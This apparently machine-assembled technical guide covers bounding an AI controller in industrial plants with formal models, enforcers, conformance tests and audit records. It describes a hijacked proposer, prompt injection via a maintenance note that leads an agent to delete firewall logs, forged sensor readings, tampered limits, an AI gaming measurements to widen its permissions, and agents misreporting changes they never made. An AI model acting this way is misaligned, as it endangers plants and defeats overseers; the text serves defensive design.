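The engineer can look for such gaps by replacing the AI in a simulator with a search program. The program tries to cause as much valve movement, idle time or scrap as it can using only permitted actions, and process engineers then judge whether the worst results are acceptable. The engineer can also run a trial in which the AI only advises, list every permitted suggestion that is unlike anything in the operators' logs, and ask the operators about each one.

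A finding should become a hard limit in the bounding model if it reveals a risk of serious or hard-to-reverse damage. A less serious finding, such as a somewhat higher energy bill, belongs in the AI's objective.

### What recorded data can establish

According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety properties carry over from a model to a plant if and only if the model's predicted sets contain everything the plant can do. Nobody can observe everything a plant can do, so tests compare the predictions with measurements.

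Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three grades of conformance:

- *Reachset conformance* requires each measured value to lie in the set predicted for that moment. This is enough to show that a planned series of commands never takes the level above 95.
- *Trace conformance* requires the model to be able to reproduce the whole sequence of measured values. Rules about order need this grade.
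- *Simulation conformance* requires the model to reproduce the sequence of internal states as well.

The difference between the first two matters when values depend on each other. Suppose a model predicts that pressure will be either high for two readings or low for two readings, and the plant's pressure goes from high to low. Each reading matches a value predicted for that time, but the sequence matches neither prediction. A valid proof from the model that high pressure always lasts for two readings would therefore not hold for the plant.

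An enforcer recalculates the permitted range from each state, so it needs the strictest grade. For every state in the envelope and every permitted command, the plant's next state must lie in the predicted set.

Ordinary model fitting does not provide this, because it minimises the average error. A valve that delivers 10% too much half the time and 10% too little the other half has an average error of zero. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary model, add uncertain terms where it may be wrong, and compute the smallest bounds on these terms that cover every recorded run. For the tank, the uncertain term could be the valve's percentage error, and the largest error in the recordings would set the bound.

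They also estimate how well the result covers new runs. If the engineer fits *p* bounds to *n* recorded runs, the expected probability that a new run stays within the predictions throughout is at least

1 − *p*/(*n* + 1).

With one bound, 99 runs are enough for 99% coverage. If each run lasts an hour, about one run every four days can still fall outside the predictions, so the plant also needs a margin and an alarm.

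Lützow and colleagues applied the method to a car brake on a test bench, using eight stops with dry, wet and corroded discs. A conventional model fitted to six of the stops together had a mean-square pressure error roughly 8 to 16 times that of models fitted to each stop separately. The model with uncertainty bounds covered all six stops and the two not used to fit it. But with six bounds and six stops, the formula guarantees only 14%, and the team says useful guarantees would need considerably more tests.

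The formula also assumes that new runs are statistically similar to the recorded ones. This is a problem when an AI takes over from human operators, because the recordings contain the operators' commands and the AI may choose others. The engineer should record additional runs with commands from the whole permitted range, particularly its edges, while an operator supervises.

### Testing events and faults

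For a discrete model, the engineer can start by replaying a production log and checking that the model allows every event at the moment it happened. If the number of parts in the buffer rises although machine 1 has not finished, an event is missing. The engineer could discover the worker's habit from the cell's log this way, if the buffer has a sensor and the worker has done it before.

The next test covers the states and events already in the model. The cell's ten permitted states have 16 possible transitions, of which seven are permitted starts and nine are machine completions. In 13 other combinations of a state and a start command, the enforcer must refuse the command. An engineer can try all 29 cases in an afternoon. In a larger plant, testing should start with the states that are one event away from a forbidden state.

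Fault injection then introduces events that should not happen. In the cell, the engineer can leave a part in the buffer after an unload command, block the counting sensor, or cut the power while parts are in the machines. Deliberately falsified readings need the protection described in the next section. *A formal specification of the desired software behaviour* (2025) models the Princess Marijke lock complex in the Netherlands, including sensor and actuator failures. The paper reports several errors in the model that were found by checking it against a large set of requirements.

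Software built from a correct model can still contain errors. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that verified synthesis needs rigorous testing because the result passes through several formalisms and tools before it runs. The paper derives a reference model from the verified controller so that engineers can test the finished code against it. It also warns that a faulty tool chain might hide real errors.

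Engineers can run these tests in stages. *Development of a 3D Digital Twin of the Swalmen Tunnel* (2021) describes a sequence for a road tunnel that starts with a simulated controller and plant, then connects a real controller to the simulated plant, and ends with the real plant. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) uses five layers of evidence for a robot supervisor, each checking a different step between the specification and the hardware. The last layer was more than a dozen flights, in several of which the robot temporarily lost its position signal. The paper treats the robot's recoveries as qualitative evidence, not as an estimate of reliability.

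### How much deviation a supervisor tolerates

An engineer can compute which deviations a supervisor tolerates instead of trying faults one at a time. Shih and colleagues represent a deviation as extra transitions in the plant model. For example, the failed unload mentioned earlier becomes an unload event that leaves the buffer full. The supervisor tolerates a set of extra transitions if the system can't reach a forbidden state even when all of them are possible.

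Even Shih and colleagues' cell with one machine and one buffer place has 101 possible extra transitions and therefore 2¹⁰¹ sets of them. Most of these transitions make no physical sense, such as one in which a machine produces parts from nothing. The team asked a language model to list the plausible transitions and then checked every combination of those with a conventional algorithm.

GPT-5.2 listed 18 deviations for the cell, and the supervisor tolerated 15 of them together. The failed unload was among the other three. In a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses, the supervisor tolerated seven of nine deviations. It tolerated an operator pressing "enter" repeatedly, but not an operator selecting the wrong beam and then correcting the choice, the sequence that led to the real accidents.

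The algorithm found two sets of deviations that a communication protocol can tolerate, each as large as possible. The protocol can tolerate either set but not both together, a limit that testing faults one by one would have missed.

The calculation is exact, but it relies on an inexact list of deviations. The researchers inspected the deviations themselves and judged 89% of GPT-5.2's for the cell physically possible, compared with 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet's longer list of 26 made the algorithm exceed its 24-hour limit. An impossible deviation only wastes time, but a missing one leaves a danger unexamined, and the two models had only 14 deviations in common.

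The method also adds transitions only between existing states and only for existing events. Adding a part by hand is neither a machine start nor a machine completion, so the engineer has to add that event to the model first. Despite this limitation, the method is a good source of fault-injection tests. Each deviation the supervisor does not tolerate calls for a sensor, a mechanical safeguard or a stricter rule.

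### Alarms when prediction and measurement diverge

After the command of 8, ModelPlex's model monitor accepts any level between 78 and 88. The faulty valve triggers an alarm only if almost nothing flows out and the level reaches 88.8. With an outflow of 1, the reading is 87.8, which the monitor accepts. The valve could therefore be faulty for months undetected, then cause an overflow on the first day that downstream demand stops.

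A flow meter on the outlet or a weekly test with the outlet shut would expose the fault much sooner. The alarm should also sound before the error uses up the margin. If the calculation allows for an excess of 10%, an alarm at 5% gives the maintenance team time to repair the valve while the proof still holds.

Disturbances can change too. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) simulates disturbances that vary gradually between small and large, without giving the controller their current distribution. A margin based on one calm month could be too small once disturbances grow, so the recordings should cover different seasons, products and work shifts.

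### Renewing the proof after a change

Small changes can invalidate a model. On the brake test bench, Lützow and colleagues doubled one gain in the pressure controller, which is purely a software change. Pressure then built up faster, and for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it was outside the range the old model predicted. They updated the model with a single new stop, which raised one of its uncertainty bounds from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73.

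They describe different updates for different situations:

- If new data arrive and the plant has not changed, the bounds may only grow, so the model continues to cover the old data.
- If the plant has changed and new data exist, the old bounds may shrink gradually while the model covers all the new data.
- If the plant has changed and no new data exist, the engineer widens the bounds by judgement. This is a sensible precaution, but it provides no statistical guarantee.

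The proof may not need to change. The proof for the train holds for all positive values of its braking rate, so new brakes require only a new measurement of that rate. Replacing a fast valve with a slow one changes the structure of the model and requires a new proof. For an automaton, the engineer runs the synthesis again.

Lützow and colleagues also prove that conformant models of individual components combine into a conformant model of the whole system if the engineer describes the connections correctly. After replacing a pump, the engineer can therefore retest the pump alone and recalculate the rest. Combining models this way usually widens the prediction, which shrinks the permitted set.

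The engineer should also repeat the comparison with recorded data after retraining the AI. The plant itself has not changed, but the retrained AI may take it into states that the recordings barely cover.

### Monitors that adjust themselves

An adaptive monitor for the tank might assume at first that the valve delivers up to 10% too much, and permit an inflow of 7.5. If measurements show that the excess is at most 2%, it can permit 7.9.

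Feng and colleagues give this approach a statistical guarantee. The engineer sets a total probability of failure, such as one in a million, and each new estimate uses up part of it. If the measurement noise follows a normal distribution, averaging *n* measurements gives an upper bound of

average + *z* × *σ*/√*n*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of one measurement. For a failure probability of one in a million, *z* is about 4.75. If *σ* is 5 percentage points, one measurement of the valve gives a bound 24 points above the measured excess, and 100 measurements give a bound 2.4 points above the average.

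The AI may decide when to make an estimate and which measurements to combine, but it must not see their values beforehand. Otherwise, it could discard unfavourable measurements and so extend its own permissions. For the same reason, the monitor never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle.

Feng and colleagues compared agents with no shield, a fixed shield and an adaptive shield. The table shows their average scores after training (higher is better) and the average number of crashes the unshielded agent caused during training.

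| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varying, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, as expected, since the simulators satisfied the assumptions of the proof. The scores are more informative because they show how much a fixed, cautious model can reduce performance. Writing such a monitor takes expertise but not necessarily much time. Of the 32 statements that needed proof, 27 required little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

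The main risk in a plant is wear. The method assumes that a quantity like the valve's error is constant, so the bound on it can only tighten. If the valve then wears, the monitor still permits 7.9. The train example suggests a remedy, because its bound on the track's slope widens as the train moves away from where the slope was last measured. An engineer could similarly let the bound on the valve's error widen with every operating hour, at the fastest plausible rate of wear, until new measurements narrow it again.

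*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a neural network to learn the plant's hidden properties. In simulated tasks outside its training conditions, the method reduced safety violations but did not eliminate them. Its theory bounds an average rate of harm, not the harm in each run, which is too weak a guarantee for a hazard such as a solvent overflow.

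Other monitors change the rules themselves. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The model assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, the original guarantee no longer covers what the enforcer will do. The software detects this, pauses the AI and looks for a weaker assumption under which the rules can still be met. If there is none, it weakens a rule.

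When high water and methane coincide in the mine, no controller can satisfy both rules. Running the pump may cause an explosion, and leaving it off may let the mine flood. A program can find this conflict, but a person should decide which risk to accept, preferably before the situation occurs.

Automatic repair can also remove too much. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes how an earlier repair method replaced an assumption and a guarantee with conditions that are always true when it was applied to software that shares a data bus between users. The new specification was consistent but no longer required anything on those two points. With a less drastic repair that was also possible, the bus has to be active only when a user has access. In a plant, the fallback controller should run while an engineer reviews the proposed repair.

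### Does a good enough model make the AI unnecessary?

If engineers know the plant well enough to bound the AI, they could arguably use the same model to control the plant and leave out the AI. This is right for some tasks, such as running the two-machine cell with a few dispatching rules or finding a recovery path in a known state machine.

But a model needs much less information to bound an AI than to replace it. To keep the tank from overflowing, the engineer needs to know the valve's speed and its largest error, and to assume that nothing flows out. A prediction of "between 78 and 88" is enough for this, though almost useless for planning production. To choose well between 4 and 7.5, a controller has to anticipate demand, energy prices and the next batch, and the bounding model contains none of these.

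In the mine pump example, a simple controller computed from the rules pumps only when the water is high. The rules also permit pumping earlier, which saves money if electricity is cheap at that moment. Georgescu and colleagues found that when a task included an additional goal such as saving money, these fixed controllers often did much worse than learning agents behind an enforcer.

The objection identifies a real drawback. A conventional controller mostly keeps the plant in familiar states, so a gap in its model may never matter. An AI that searches for better actions is more likely to run into the gap, so it needs a more complete list of requirements than the controller it replaces. Uncertainty in the model also shrinks the permitted set, which reduces the AI's possible advantage. Before paying for the extra tests, a plant operator can run the AI and a well-tuned conventional controller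 behind the same enforcer in a simulator. If their results are close, the conventional controller is the better choice.

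## Protecting the enforcement from manipulation

Tests with recorded data and injected faults provide little evidence about whether the enforcement would withstand an attacker. Even if recorded runs support 99% coverage, an attacker would look for a case in the remaining 1% and make it happen.

An assessor can instead assume that an attacker controls one part of the system at a time, and work out which guarantees remain.

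| Part the attacker controls | Guarantee kept | Guarantee lost | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Every command is in the permitted set, and the plant stays in its envelope | The work gets done, with acceptable quality and wear | Typed commands, limits on how often the AI may act, a fallback controller |
| Sensors | Each command stays within its fixed numerical limits | The plant stays in its envelope | Independent sensors, comparison of related readings |
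| Bounding model or its parameters | The enforcer applies the rules it has | The rules protect the plant | Signed and numbered versions, separate authority for changes |
| Enforcer | Whatever the controllers' interlocks and the safety functions guarantee | Everything that depends on the bounding model | A small program on protected hardware |
| A second route to the actuators | Whatever the safety functions guarantee, if the attacker can't reach them too | Everything that depends on the bounding model | Network segmentation, write protection, physical switches |

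### A hijacked proposer

An attacker can corrupt the data a policy learns from, or hide an instruction in text that a language model reads, such as a maintenance note. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, gives an example from office computing. An agent that installs security updates receives a request to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. It deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, although the person asking has no authority over the logs.

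A rule in the agent's prompt is weak protection, because the attacker's text ends up in the same context window as the rule. Gu and Zhu also consider three other common defences. A classifier judges whether a message looks malicious, access control decides who may act, and a sandbox limits the damage an action can do. None of these tracks which actions have already happened and what they have used up, but an enforcer with a bounding model does. Its decisions also don't depend on how persuasively a request is worded.

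*Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (2026) states the resulting guarantee for a language model that plans work in a mobile-phone network. Let *o* be the model's output, *x* the state of the network and *F* the set of allowed plans. If the software can decode *o* as a plan, it removes every part that is not allowed. Otherwise it uses a fixed rule to pick a fallback plan from *F*. Calling the result *V*(*o*, *x*), this gives

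*V*(*o*, *x*) ∈ *F* for every *o*.

The argument assumes nothing about *o*, so it also covers output that an attacker has dictated. The main security benefit of a bounding model is that the engineer doesn't have to predict how someone might trick the AI. The guarantee also covers an AI that behaves well only during testing, a risk that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention. The allowed plans in the phone network are always the same, but the permitted set in a plant depends on the current state, so the guarantee there also requires accurate readings of that state.

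Single-use approvals stop a hijacked agent from reusing an old approval, but the agent could still try to use a valid one for something else. In Gu and Zhu's design, an approval can therefore include a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the approved file. In the paint shop, a shift leader's approval would then allow one batch with one exact oven recipe. If an attacker changed the recipe's temperature afterwards, the fingerprint would no longer match. If the recipe was already malicious when the shift leader approved it, the approval would still be valid, and Gu and Zhu's guarantee does not cover that case.

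### The worst permitted action

A hijacked proposer can still choose the worst permitted action, repeatedly and at the worst moment. In the two-machine cell, it can leave both machines idle all day. In the tank example, it can hold the inflow at zero until the tank runs dry, because the rule computed earlier sets only an upper limit. If demand is steady at 5.5 percentage points a minute, it can also switch the inflow between 4 and 7 every minute. That is 1,440 valve movements a day, which would wear out a valve built for 100,000 movements in about ten weeks.

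The search program that looks for gaps in the rules can estimate this damage. If the AI has not been hijacked, the engineer can rely on the AI's objective to limit minor losses, such as a higher energy bill. A hijacked AI no longer pursues that objective, so any loss that the owner could not bear until someone notices needs a hard limit or an alarm.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on software agents, recommends limiting the rate and total cost of an agent's actions, both in short bursts and over longer periods. A limit of six valve movements an hour would extend the valve's life in this attack to almost two years. But the AI could make all six movements in the first six minutes, and the tank's guarantee depends on the valve being able to start closing at any time. The fallback controller must therefore be able to move the valve even after the AI has reached its limit.

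An attacker who can't get a harmful command accepted may try to make the enforcer refuse commands endlessly, which can also slow its other work. An attacker on the network can get a similar result by delaying messages. In one experiment by D'Agati and colleagues, the delay was longer than the time commands stayed valid, so the enforcer in effect shut the AI out.

When the number of attempts is fixed, the damage an attacker can do depends on the fallback. If the fallback can run the process for days, the plant loses some efficiency, but if it can only shut the process down, anyone who hijacks the AI can stop production.

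### Typed-plan firewalls

Petel proposed typed-plan firewalls for plant control in 2026. D'Agati and colleagues describe them as converting a planner's output into typed commands, each tied to a particular version of the policy. The firewalls fail closed, meaning they reject whatever they can't check, and they record each rejection in a form that an engineer can replay.

For the tank, a language model's paragraph about rising demand would have to become a command such as "set inflow, 8, policy version 12" before the firewall processed it. Any instruction hidden in the rest of the paragraph would have no effect on the valve. If an engineer had since tightened the limits and issued version 13, the firewall could refuse the command and request a new plan. D'Agati and colleagues point out that such firewalls do not recheck a plan when the plant's state changes, so the controller still has to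 detect stale commands.

*Autonomy in Check* (2026) tested a similar design in a computer network, where a program called a governor checked structured requests from a planner. In a run without an attack, a language model made 473 decisions. Of these, 422 were mostly prose or malformed text, which the software converted to "do nothing". The governor accepted 13 of the other 51 and refused 38.

The governor refused three-quarters of the requests in normal operation, so an alarm set to sound when it refused more than half would have sounded with no attacker present. An engineer has to measure the normal refusal rate before setting the threshold, and a planner whose requests are refused this often makes attacks harder to notice.

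Another test simulated an attack that made the planner keep switching between policies, like the valve that moves every minute. A rule requiring a pause between changes blocked 149 requests, whether the planner was a language model or a set of fixed rules. The governor did not noticeably disturb the traffic it protected, whose timing in normal operation varied by no more than 1.5 milliseconds across the four configurations tested. These results come from a network, where a refused request usually does no physical harm, so they don't show how well a plant would run with as many refusals.

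### False readings

Gu and Zhu's proof covers an attacker who controls the proposer but not one who controls the sensors. A false sensor reading can make the enforcer approve a dangerous command even if the AI is uncompromised.

Suppose the tank is 80 percent full, nothing flows out, and the AI asks for an inflow of 8 every minute. An attacker makes the level gauge read as if 10 points were flowing out each minute.

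| Minute | Inflow | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 78 | 88 |
| 2 | 8 | 76 | 96 |
| 3 | 8 | 74 | 104 |

The enforcer permits all of these commands, and the tank overflows in the third minute. ModelPlex's model monitor raises no alarm, because an outflow of 10 is possible and each reading is consistent with the last. The monitor would catch a sudden drop from 80 to 60, but not false readings that are consistent with the plant's physics.

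A flow meter on the outlet would show that nothing is leaving the tank, unless the attacker falsifies that reading too. The meter should use different wiring and a different network from the level gauge. An attacker could still falsify readings by amounts small enough to pass as measurement error, but comparing total inflow and outflow over several hours makes this harder. The last protection is a level switch wired directly to the emergency trip. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses.

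False events can do the same in the two-machine cell. If an attacker falsely reports that machine 2 has taken a part, the enforcer marks a full buffer place as free. Gu and Zhu require the source of each event to authenticate itself, usually with a secret key. This stops an outsider from inventing events, but it doesn't help if someone has covered the sensor or altered its calibration.

### Changed limits

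Changing the bounding model may be the hardest attack to notice, because the enforcer keeps working and every log entry looks normal. The tank's valve can change the inflow by only 3 points a minute, and the model records this limit. If an attacker changes the recorded limit to 10, the enforcer calculates that the valve can close within a minute and permits an inflow of 10 at a level of 80. The real valve needs four minutes to close, and in that time the level would reach 102 if nothing flowed out.

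The engineer who approves the model digitally signs the file with a private key kept off the plant network. The enforcer uses the matching public key to check the signature and does not load a file that has changed since the engineer signed it. The signature proves who approved the limits but not that they are correct, so a second person should check each change before anyone signs it.

Signatures alone don't stop an attacker from reinstalling an old model. If a plant replaces a fast valve with a slower one, the model for the fast valve still has a valid signature. Each model needs a version number, and the enforcer should reject any number lower than the current one. To return to earlier limits, the engineer signs them again under a new number.

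The people who run the AI should not hold the signing key. They are under pressure to raise production, and an attacker who took over one of their accounts would also gain control of the limits. A physical switch on the controller adds protection by restricting remote programming, and a remote attacker cannot move it. Tom's Hardware's *US cybersecurity agency issues an urgent alert* lists such switches among the steps the agency recommends taking immediately.

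Some limits can change without anyone changing the signed file. An adaptive monitor widens the permitted range when measurements suggest that the valve is accurate, so false measurements can widen it too. The signed model should include a maximum that no estimate may exceed. When an engineer fits uncertainty bounds to recorded runs, an attacker can make the plant look more predictable than it is by deleting the worst runs. The recordings therefore need the same protection as the model.

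### An enforcer small enough to verify

If an attacker controls the enforcer, the bounding model no longer protects anything. The best defence is to keep the enforcer small, because a short program has fewer flaws and an assessor can check all of it. The tank's four inequalities and the cell's counter are easily small enough to check in full.

Larger programs, such as simulations, can run on another computer that may refuse a proposal but never approve one on its own. The same restriction suits a second language model acting as a critic, which *SoK* suggests for dangers that fixed checks miss. A critic that reads the same maintenance note as the first model may follow the same hidden instruction. If the critic can only refuse proposals, hijacking it can reduce production but does not weaken the bound.

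The enforcer also needs protection from other software on its computer. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) adds a check based on the physical system's behaviour to a controller and protects it with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from other software. This makes the check harder to alter, but the check can't verify that the readings it receives are true.

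### Other routes to the machines

Attackers who can write directly to the controllers can bypass both the AI and the enforcer. The US National Security Agency and four other agencies report in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers are using AI-generated scripts to do this at American sites. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targeted models include safety controllers. The agencies believe the attackers are probably still exploring and preparing for later disruption.

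In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, later called Triton, on the safety controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The malware caused a fault, the controllers stopped the plant, and investigators then discovered the intrusion. The controllers had a key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming.

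Certification would not have prevented this, because its reliability targets cover faults, whereas an attacker can make a safety function fail during the emergency it is meant to handle. The safety controllers therefore also need their own network, and someone has to check the position of the key switch.

To block direct access to controllers, NSA and its partners recommend keeping them off the internet and separating plant networks from office networks. Only approved engineering computers should be able to program a controller, and its write protection and password should be enabled. Staff should compare the controller's software with a protected reference copy and investigate any write command sent outside planned maintenance.

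The international standard IEC 62443 organises this separation into zones, which group equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between zones. D'Agati and colleagues propose putting the enforcer, its database and its gateway in one zone and making everyone who connects to it authenticate, but their prototype does not yet do this. A simple test before start-up is to try to reach every controller from the AI's computer and confirm that every attempt fails.

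The restrictions should also apply to people. *Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* warned in 2013 that one compromised computer or user account was often enough to control physical machinery. It proposed C2, an enforcement mechanism that limited what operators and controllers could do with a device. In the cell, a check inside machine 1's controller tests a start command from a technician's laptop the same way as one from the AI. The check can't help if an attacker replaces the controller's program, so the controller needs the write protection too.

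### What the agencies recommend

In their joint guidance of December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. An agent that proposes set-points to an independent enforcer can comply with this advice, because the enforcer makes the safety decision. Using a language model to judge whether another model's command is safe goes against it.

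The agencies recommend defining safe operating bounds for equipment, partly to detect when an AI has drifted or someone has tampered with it. They also recommend that operators set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The guidance does not explain how to compute such bounds or require a program to enforce them, so a plant could follow it with alarms alone, whereas a bounding model enforces the bounds.

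The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They hold people responsible for functional safety, regardless of the tools used. A bounding model does not replace this oversight, since a person may notice a harmful pattern of permitted commands. But someone who has to approve a valve setting every minute will probably stop reading the requests. Human approval is more useful for rare decisions with serious consequences, such as restarting a line or changing a limit.

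The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This suits an AI that only advises. An AI that controls equipment needs a connection into the plant, so the engineer should provide a single one that carries only typed commands to the enforcer.

The guidance is voluntary, and its version history lists no revisions. The May 2026 advice on AI agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners does not revise it and mainly concerns office and business systems. Its one stricter recommendation is that organisations use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. A plant could sensibly judge that risk by the worst action an agent is permitted to take. For example, an agent that can at worst waste some steam might qualify as low-risk, but one that can stop the whole site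 would not.

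## Recording decisions and showing conformity with the law

Without records, an operator may be unable to prove that a plant has stayed within its bounds, even if it has done so for years. If a tank overflows, investigators will ask what level the enforcer read, which limits were in force and what the valve did. The enforcer overwrites its data on the plant's state at every decision, so the software has to record these facts as each decision is made.

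### The record of one decision

Suppose the enforcer uses projection, so the AI's request for a tank inflow of 9 becomes 8. A complete record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and time | No. 48213, 10:00:00 |
| Observed state and its source | Level 80, from the level gauge at 09:59:59; last inflow 7, from the inlet flow meter |
| Proposal | Inflow 9 |
| Proposer version | Policy 3.1, with a digest of its weights |
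| Bounding-model version | 12 |
| Permitted set | 4 to 8 |
| Verdict | Forbidden; nearest permitted value sent instead |
| Rule applied | *x* + *u* + *r*(*u*) ≤ 95; for *u* = 9 the sum is 98 |
| Command sent | Inflow 8, at 10:00:00 |
| Observed effect | Measured inflow 8; level 84 at 10:01:00 |

The last field stays empty until the plant has responded, so the software fills it in a minute later under the same identifier. If the software copied the command into this field instead, the record would show a stuck valve as working.

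The enforcer and the valve's controller, not the AI, should write the record, because Joo and Kim's agents reported changes they had never made. The enforcer should also make an entry when no proposal arrives, because otherwise nobody can distinguish an idle AI from a broken log. Masking keeps forbidden values out of the proposal field, so an engineer who wants to see that the network preferred a forbidden value such as 9 must also store its original probabilities.

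One record a minute adds up to 525,600 a year, or about half a gigabyte at a kilobyte each, so there is little reason to keep only a sample. Each record can include a digest of the previous one, which makes later deletions and edits easier to detect.

### Replaying records against the model

An engineer can use the records to check whether the enforcer applied its model correctly. This doesn't require running the AI again, because the record already contains the proposal. For each record, a separate program does the following:

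1. It loads the bounding model with the recorded version number and checks its signature.
2. It computes the permitted set from the recorded state and compares it with the recorded set and verdict.
3. It checks that the command sent is in the permitted set.
4. It looks up the valve's own history and searches for movements that have no record.

A difference in step 2 points to a programming error or the wrong model. A forbidden command in step 3 means something went wrong after the verdict, and a valve movement without a record suggests someone bypassed the enforcer.

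Suppose a programmer left out part of the formula, so that the enforcer allows for only one minute of closing time. For an inflow of 9, it calculates 80 + 9 + 6 = 95 and permits the request. The replay calculates 98 and reports the error. It can catch such an error only if its program doesn't share the enforcer's code and the tank was full enough for the error to change a decision. Up to a level of 73, even the correct formula permits every inflow up to 10, so the engineer should add invented records with high levels to the real ones.

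Before installing a new model, the engineer can also replay old records with it to count how many of last month's commands the new limit would have changed. For example, if version 13 allows for a valve that delivers 10% too much, the maximum at this level drops to about 7.5, and the command of 8 becomes forbidden.

Replay takes the recorded state as true. If the gauge showed 80 when the level was 90, every step passes.

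### Comparing the event log with the model

During operation, the engineer can keep comparing the model with the production log to find behaviour the model still lacks. Researchers in process mining, the field that studies such event logs, call this conformance checking. One common method is to run the log through a Petri net and count the missing or leftover tokens.

Suppose the two-machine cell's log shows that machine 1 starts and finishes once, and machine 2 then starts and finishes twice. The second start of machine 2 needs a part from the buffer, but according to the net, the buffer is empty. The program adds the missing token and carries on. In reality, a worker had put a reworked part into the buffer and started machine 2 by hand.

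At the end, the monitor place holds three "free space" tokens, although the buffer has room for only two parts. Without the part-counting sensor, the enforcer would allow three parts into the buffer, which could overflow hours after the worker had left.

Process miners often summarise the result as a fitness score:

½ (1 − missing ÷ consumed) + ½ (1 − left over ÷ produced).

In this log, the net consumes 13 tokens and produces 13, including those at the start and end. One token is missing and one is left over, so the score is 12/13, or about 92%. That may be good enough for an office process, but here the deviation that lowered the score could be an overflow. In a plant, somebody has to explain every deviation, whatever the score.

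Deviations can have causes other than missing events. If two controllers' clocks are out of sync, events can be logged in the wrong order, and a start without a decision record may come from a command that bypassed the enforcer. The log has to come from the machines' controllers and sensors because the enforcer's records do not include the worker's part or commands that bypass the enforcer.

### Why an action was allowed and why the AI chose it

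The record shows that the enforcer rejected 9 because the level could have reached 98, but it doesn't show why the AI requested 9. The AI may have predicted higher demand, or it may have learned during training that the enforcer would reduce the request anyway.

To check whether the enforcement worked, investigators need only the reason for the verdict on a command. The AI's reason for issuing the command matters when permitted commands keep causing trouble, for example when a valve wears out because it moves every minute.

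How an engineer can look for that reason depends on the proposer. An optimiser has an explicit objective, so the engineer can calculate how much worse its plan would have been with an inflow of 8. For a neural network, the engineer can rerun the stored version with one input changed, such as a lower demand forecast, and check whether the output is still 9. This shows only part of what the request depended on. A language model can generate a written reason, but this is just another output and may not match what produced the request. It belongs in a separate field, marked as the AI's own account.

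Rerunning a proposer also requires its complete input, its random seed and its exact version. The supplier of an online language model may withdraw that version, and then nobody can repeat the decision. The verdict can still be explained, because it depends only on the recorded state and the bounding model.

### Indicators during operation

Nobody will read half a million records a year, so operators need a few summary figures, but a problem can make any of these figures look good.

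| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals refused | An AI that has drifted, or an attack | It falls when the AI stops proposing anything, and it is always zero with masking |
| Time spent near a limit | Little margin for errors in the model | A good optimiser often works near a limit, and a gauge that reads too low hides the problem |
| Use of the fallback | Late or unacceptable proposals | After months without use, nobody knows whether the fallback still works |
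| Measurements outside the predicted range | A wrong parameter or a missing event | If the prediction is very wide, almost nothing falls outside it |
| Share of requests that people approve | Whether the AI's requests make sense to operators | A share of 100% may mean that nobody reads them |

An average refusal rate can hide a concentration of refusals near the bound. If the enforcer refuses 14 of the tank's 1,440 requests in a day, the refusal rate is about 1%. If all 14 came in the one hour when the tank was nearly full, the rate in that hour was 23%, and the AI performs badly where the bound matters. Reporting refusals by tank level would show this.

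Managers should also avoid turning these figures into targets. The easiest way to reduce refusals is to widen the limits.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union will soon require some of these records by law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers single machines and groups of machines that work together as a whole, such as the two-machine cell. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

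Section 1.2.1 of Annex III contains the rules for control systems. Some apply only to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- **Task and movement.** The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- **Decision data.** Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year after collection.
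- **Correction.** It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The rule on task and movement comes closest to requiring a bounding model. A list of typed commands can define the task, and limits on position and speed can define the movement space. But the Regulation doesn't prescribe a formal model or a separate enforcer, so a manufacturer could try to show conformity in other ways. A fallback controller and an operator's override help meet the rule on correction.

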